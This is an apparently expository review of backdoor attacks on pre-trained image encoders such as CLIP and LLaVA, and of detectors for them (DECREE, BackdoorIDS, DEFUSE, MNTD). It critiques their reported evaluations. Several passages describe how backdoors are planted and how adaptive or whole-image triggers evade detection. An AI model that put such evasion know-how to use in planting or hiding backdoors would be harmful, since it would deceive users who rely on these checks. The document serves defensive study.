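Many self-supervised encoders come from contrastive learning. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, illustrate it with a method called SimCLR. Training makes two altered copies of every image, for example by cropping and blurring, and pushes the encoder to give copies of the same image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Similarity here is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For copies i and j of one image, the loss is

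ℓ = −log( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) )

where z is the vector for a copy, k runs over every copy except i, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, a matching copy at a similarity of 0.9 and two copies of another image at 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If the matching copy is only at 0.5, the loss is 0.64.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, applies the same idea to an image encoder and a text encoder. It can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's. An autoencoder's encoder learns from reconstructing images instead, and its latent is often a grid that keeps the image's layout.

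The usual attack on contrastive encoders gives every triggered image an embedding close to that of a target the attacker chose. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean encoder, the average similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, it was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it.

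### Testing the classifier built on the encoder

An existing detector can be used on a classifier built from the suspect encoder. Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They built classifiers for three tasks and tested them with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model at an anomaly index of 2, and ABS, which flags one at a trigger success rate of 88%.

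| Task of the classifier | Neural Cleanse index | Success rate of ABS's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 100% |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 1.23 | 44% |
| German traffic signs | 1.49 | 36% |

The encoder is the same in all three rows, but both detectors found the backdoor only in the task that contains the attacker's target. A defender would have to guess that task and have data for it. If the user classifies images with CLIP by comparing them to written sentences, there is no trained classifier to test.

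Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor inherited from an encoder even when the classifier's task includes the target class. In the 2021 evaluation by Jia and colleagues, all three tasks did, but Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in each, with indices of 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for house numbers and 1.251 for STL-10. Feng and colleagues later measured a much higher index of 2.18 for house numbers, although both groups used encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the same kind of attack. In a further test by Feng and colleagues on classifiers for house numbers, Neural Cleanse missed only one encoder and ABS missed none. The 2021 evaluation is therefore good evidence that Neural Cleanse can miss inherited backdoors, but only weak evidence of how often it does. It tested one classifier per task and reported no indices for clean classifiers for comparison.

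Jia and colleagues also ran MNTD on 20 STL-10 classifiers, ten built on a clean encoder and ten on a backdoored one. They trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow classifiers, with random triggers from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels, and then 50 meta-classifiers. The meta-classifiers' average accuracy was 50%, with a standard deviation of zero, so each must have classified exactly ten of the 20 correctly, most likely by giving all 20 the same label.

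They suspect that MNTD failed because the attack does not interfere with the downstream classifier's training. Another possible explanation is that the shadow classifiers were trained on labelled STL-10 images, whereas the suspect ones used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. MNTD's scores are known to shift when suspect and shadow models differ in their training, and a large enough shift would put all 20 suspect classifiers on the same side of the threshold. The evaluation gives only accuracy, but an AUC would have shown whether the threshold or the ranking was at fault. The ten backdoored classifiers also share one encoder, so they are closer to one test case than to ten.

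A system with a clean image encoder can still contain a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers CLIP classifiers whose developers tuned the text prompts instead of the encoders. A backdoor in those prompts changes the text embeddings but leaves the image embeddings largely unchanged. A test of the image encoder would correctly find no backdoor, so a buyer has to test the assembled system as well.

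### Clustering all the embeddings

Without class labels, the simplest version of activation clustering runs k-means once on the embeddings of all images together. But images of different things also form groups. Suppose three animals have embeddings at 0, 1 and 2, three vehicles at 10, 11 and 12, and two triggered images at 15. Splitting the animals from everything else gives a total squared distance of 23.2, while isolating the triggered images gives 154, so k-means with two clusters groups the triggered images with the vehicles.

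With three clusters, the triggered images get their own cluster, and the total falls to 4. But the defender doesn't know how many natural groups the data contain, and still has to decide which cluster holds the triggered images. Exclusionary reclassification can't help because it compares predictions with training labels, which are missing here. The size test assumes one clean group per class, and a high silhouette score may only reflect the difference between natural groups, such as animals and vehicles.

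Feng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.99, so a detector could look for unusual density instead. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) includes such a detector in its comparison, DBCL, which flags images whose embeddings have an unusual local density. The paper scores detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which for random guessing equals the share of triggered images, apparently half in this test. DBCL scored 0.96 on a poisoned CLIP encoder but only 0.52 and 0.51 on two poisoned encoders trained on images alone, so a detector that works on one kind of encoder may be useless on another.

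A defender who has the training set can use clusters as substitute labels. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) train an encoder on the suspect data and a clustering model on its embeddings. They then mask parts of each training image and look for sharp changes in the clustering model's output, which they assume occur when the mask hides a trigger. On a poisoned set of 100 ImageNet classes, they report detecting triggers with 96% accuracy, compared with 3% for an earlier method. Someone who buys a finished encoder can't use this method, because they don't have the poisoned training images.

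### Testing embedding distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs the least change because it does not use labels. The defender compares the embeddings of a suspect batch with those of clean images, and must still avoid pooled values and calibrate on clean batches. The number computed from the embeddings matters more than the choice of test. For the usual attack on contrastive encoders, similarity between embeddings is a natural candidate, because the embeddings of triggered images are more alike than those of clean images.

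Averaging the similarity over all pairs in a batch can hide a small group of triggered images. If ten of 100 images carry the trigger, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs, or 0.9%, consist of two triggered images. Each image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the batch is a more sensitive measure, because all ten triggered images would score near 0.99. Near-duplicate photographs would also score high, so the clean batches used for calibration should contain about as many of them as the suspect batch.

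This would work only if the triggered embeddings stay close together. Some attacks on encoders deliberately bring the distribution of triggered embeddings closer to that of clean ones, which makes the two harder to separate. In an autoencoder, the latents of two triggered photographs may also differ as much as the photographs do.

### Feeding embeddings to the meta-classifier

To adapt MNTD, Jia and colleagues treated an encoder as a classifier and joined its embeddings for the queries into one vector. The defender had 2% of the pre-training data and trained 200 clean shadow encoders on it. The defender then backdoored a copy of each, using the same attack that the test encoders would contain but with random triggers and targets. The queries and the meta-classifier were tuned together, as in the original method.

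The test set had three clean and three backdoored encoders. The 50 meta-classifiers had an average accuracy of 52%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Each encoder accounts for about 17 points of accuracy, so a typical meta-classifier judged two, three or four of the six correctly. The result gives no sign that the method works, even though the defender knew the attack. But the test set was very small, and all 50 meta-classifiers were tested on the same six encoders. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more shadow encoders might have helped.

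The order of the numbers in an embedding may be part of the problem. A classifier's third output always belongs to the same class, but the third number in an embedding has no fixed meaning, because training from different starting weights can put the same features in different positions. One clean encoder might map an image to (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and another, equally good, to (0.4, 0.9, 0.1). A meta-classifier has to learn to ignore such differences before it can detect a backdoor.

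Comparing the queries with each other would avoid this. Ten queries have 45 pairwise similarities, and reordering an encoder's outputs does not change them. This suggestion follows from the geometry and would need testing.

Training time is another obstacle. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours for creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. At that rate, creating 2,048 backdoored encoders, the number of backdoored models in the original MNTD experiments, would take more than 11 years on one machine, not counting the clean ones.

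### DECREE

DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, tests a whole encoder without labels or shadow models. It searches for a small patch that makes the encoder give all images similar embeddings. In a backdoored encoder, the embeddings of triggered images cluster in a dense region, so a small patch is enough to move any image's embedding there. A clean encoder has no such region, so the patch must cover much more of the image.

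The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Start with a random mask m and pattern t, and stamp them on clean images: x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t.
2. Encode a batch of N stamped images and compute their average similarity, S = (1/N²) Σ cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) over all pairs p and q.
3. Adjust m and t to make the mask as small as possible while keeping S above 0.99.
4. Divide the size of the mask by the largest possible size of an image: ratio = ‖m‖₁ / max ‖x‖₁.
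5. Flag the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

(In the published formula, m marks the pixels that stay unchanged, but minimising it would then enlarge the trigger. In the version above, m marks the pixels that change.) For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest possible mask size is 3,072. A mask of size 114 gives a ratio of 0.037, so the defender rejects the encoder.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including versions of CLIP. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones, with an AUC of 99.8%. In all three missed encoders, the attacker's target was text, so triggered images can cluster around several sentences instead of one point. A check took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas the older detectors need a downstream classifier that takes more than an hour to train. The defender doesn't need the original training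 data. The ratios still separated clean from backdoored encoders when STL-10 images replaced CIFAR-10 images, and 50 images gave nearly the same ratio as 1,000.

These results are excellent for the attacks they cover, but the selection of attacks favoured detection. The triggers were fixed patches that worked on every class. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time downstream. The trigger's colour also mattered. A white square gave an average ratio of 0.037, but green and purple squares gave 0.082 and 0.081, much closer to the threshold.

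Outside that range, DECREE missed two of three newer attacks. One had a trigger spread over the whole image, and the other succeeded less than 10% of the time. Both gave ratios of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues also transferred a warping trigger and an image-dependent one from classifiers to encoders, but these succeeded on only about 10% of images in a ten-class task, which is chance level. The test therefore doesn't show whether DECREE would detect working versions of these attacks.

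They then tried an adaptive attack, which makes the embeddings of triggered images less alike. Each row below averages ten encoders.

| Attack success rate | Ratio | Verdict at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.056 | Backdoored |
| 93.6% | 0.084 | Backdoored |
| 69.9% | 0.140 | Clean |
| 31.0% | 0.276 | Clean |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. That is true of this attack, but a backdoor that works on 70% of triggered images evades DECREE and is still dangerous in most uses.

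In the 2026 comparison by Chen, Gui and colleagues, DECREE had an AUPRC of only 0.48 on the BadEncoder attack, which it had detected almost perfectly in 2023. The comparison tested how well it identifies images that carry a trigger, but DECREE was built to identify encoders that have a backdoor, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The low score is a reason not to use DECREE for filtering images, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

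### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) checks single images while the encoder is in use, hiding more and more of each image under one growing mask. It relies on the observation that an active trigger dominates the embedding, so hiding other parts of the image barely changes it. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the embedding jumps to reflect the rest of the picture. A clean image's embedding changes gradually throughout. TrojanDec uses a similar idea but masks different regions in turn.

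1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and mask them one after another in random order.
2. Encode the image after every step, and keep the first three quarters of the sequence. Beyond that, even clean images change abruptly.
3. Compute the average cosine distance P between the first five embeddings, where the distance is 1 minus the similarity.
4. Cluster the whole sequence with DBSCAN, using a radius of s × P.
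5. Treat the image as triggered if the sequence forms more than one cluster.

The constant s is 5 for small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. With s at 50, if the first five embeddings of a triggered image are on average 0.0002 apart, the radius is 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence in two. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are on average 0.002 apart, the radius is 0.1, and steps of 0.005 keep the sequence together.

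The method needs no clean reference images and no training. The table shows its results on test sets where 5% of the images carried a trigger. *DeDe* (2024), the detector in the last column, trains a decoder to rebuild each image from its embedding and flags images that the decoder rebuilds badly.

| Attack and encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Triggered images caught by DeDe |
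|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% |

BackdoorIDS caught the most in every row, and its result on LLaVA is particularly strong for a trigger blended into the whole image. Its weakness is false alarms. In the fourth row, 10,000 images would include 500 with a trigger. The detector would catch 479 of them but also flag about 2,450 clean images, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct.

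When Huang, Li and colleagues counted every flagged image as an error, accuracy on clean images fell from 79.1% to 65.7% in the first row and from 61.4% to 46.9% in the fourth. The attack success rate fell to between 3.0% and 7.6% across all five settings. This trade-off may suit a system that can send flagged images to a person, but few services could refuse a quarter of their ordinary inputs.

Huang, Li and colleagues report that using more than five embeddings in step 3 can bring false alarms close to zero with only a slight drop in detection, though their main results use five. A defender with some clean images could choose both this number and s by measuring false alarms, but the method would then depend on reference data.

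The detector failed on CLIP with a vision transformer when images were compressed to a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100. On the small ResNet, detection declined slightly at a quality of 20, but the trigger also stopped working at that level. The detector took between 0.03 seconds per image on the ResNet and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which takes 9.9 seconds to produce an answer.

The main experiments in BackdoorIDS don't include an autoencoder's encoder. The method assumes that a trigger dominates the whole embedding until masking suddenly removes its effect. If the latent is a grid, masking a patch may mostly change the nearby part of the grid, and a backdoor whose effect fades gradually would produce no sudden change in the embedding.

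### Reconstructing the image from its embedding

DEFUSE, the newest of these detectors, builds on the idea behind DeDe. If a triggered photograph of a ship has the embedding of a banana, an image generated from that embedding should show a banana. The defender fine-tunes a public image generator on clean images to turn the suspect encoder's embeddings back into pictures. A separate reference encoder φ then compares the original x with the reconstruction x̂:

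score = cos(φ(x), φ(x̂))

A low score marks the image as triggered. The score is based on content rather than pixels because an embedding keeps what the picture shows but loses most of the detail, so even the reconstruction of a clean image doesn't match the original pixel for pixel.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE had an AUPRC between 0.81 and 0.96, compared with 0.46 to 0.73 for DeDe. Chen, Gui and colleagues attribute DeDe's low scores to larger images, which were 224 pixels wide instead of the 64 in its original tests. Older figures in general may not hold for encoders in current use, which rarely work with such small images.

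The results were worse when triggers were rare. When 1% of the images had triggers and at most 10% could be removed, DEFUSE found 92.6% of the triggered images for one attack on CLIP but only 39.4% for BadEncoder. After retraining on the remaining data, BadEncoder still succeeded 87.9% of the time. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to at least 99.8% for all four attacks in this test, but few buyers have that many images they can trust. The defender must also trust the reference encoder, which comes from the same kind of public source as the suspect one.

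### How to read a failed evaluation

*Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* reports that activation clustering, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MNTD all failed to distinguish a backdoored autoencoder encoder from a clean one. This result can mean that the backdoor leaves no trace, that the detector was wrong for the task, or that the threshold was badly chosen. The details of a test usually show which of these explanations are possible.

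Clustering a mixture of clean images and images known to carry the trigger measures how separable the two groups are. A defender could not use this as a detector, because preparing the mixture requires already having the trigger. The score also depends on how the mixture is made. If every triggered image has a clean copy in the test, k-means may separate day scenes from night scenes and put both copies of each picture in the same cluster. Accuracy is then exactly 50%, even if the trigger moves every latent in the same direction. A linear classifier trained on some of the labelled latents and tested on others would reveal such a shift. If the classifier also fails, the evidence that clean and triggered latents overlap is much stronger.

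If a distribution test rejects clean batches as well as triggered ones, a rejection is not evidence of a trigger. Even when the test rejects every batch, a threshold calibrated on clean batches might separate clean from triggered batches perfectly, or their values of D might overlap completely. Only the values of D, or an AUC calculated from them, can show which is the case.

A meta-classifier that calls every model clean may still score every backdoored model higher than every clean one if its threshold is badly placed. With ten clean and ten backdoored encoders, its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, could be anything from 0% to 100%. An AUC well below 50% suggests that the meta-classifier learned some other difference between the encoders, such as the amount of training.

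When a meta-classifier misses a new attack, a useful control is to test it on unseen backdoored encoders from the same source as the shadow models it was trained on. If it misses those too, it never learned to detect backdoors, and missing the new attack is not evidence that the attack is stealthy. If it detects them and misses only the new attack, the claim of stealth is more convincing, provided that the suspect encoders had the same architecture and about as much training as the shadow models.

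The small number of models in the 2021 test limits how strongly its result can count for or against the method. With three clean and three backdoored encoders, random scores would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing a perfect ranking, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence that the method works.
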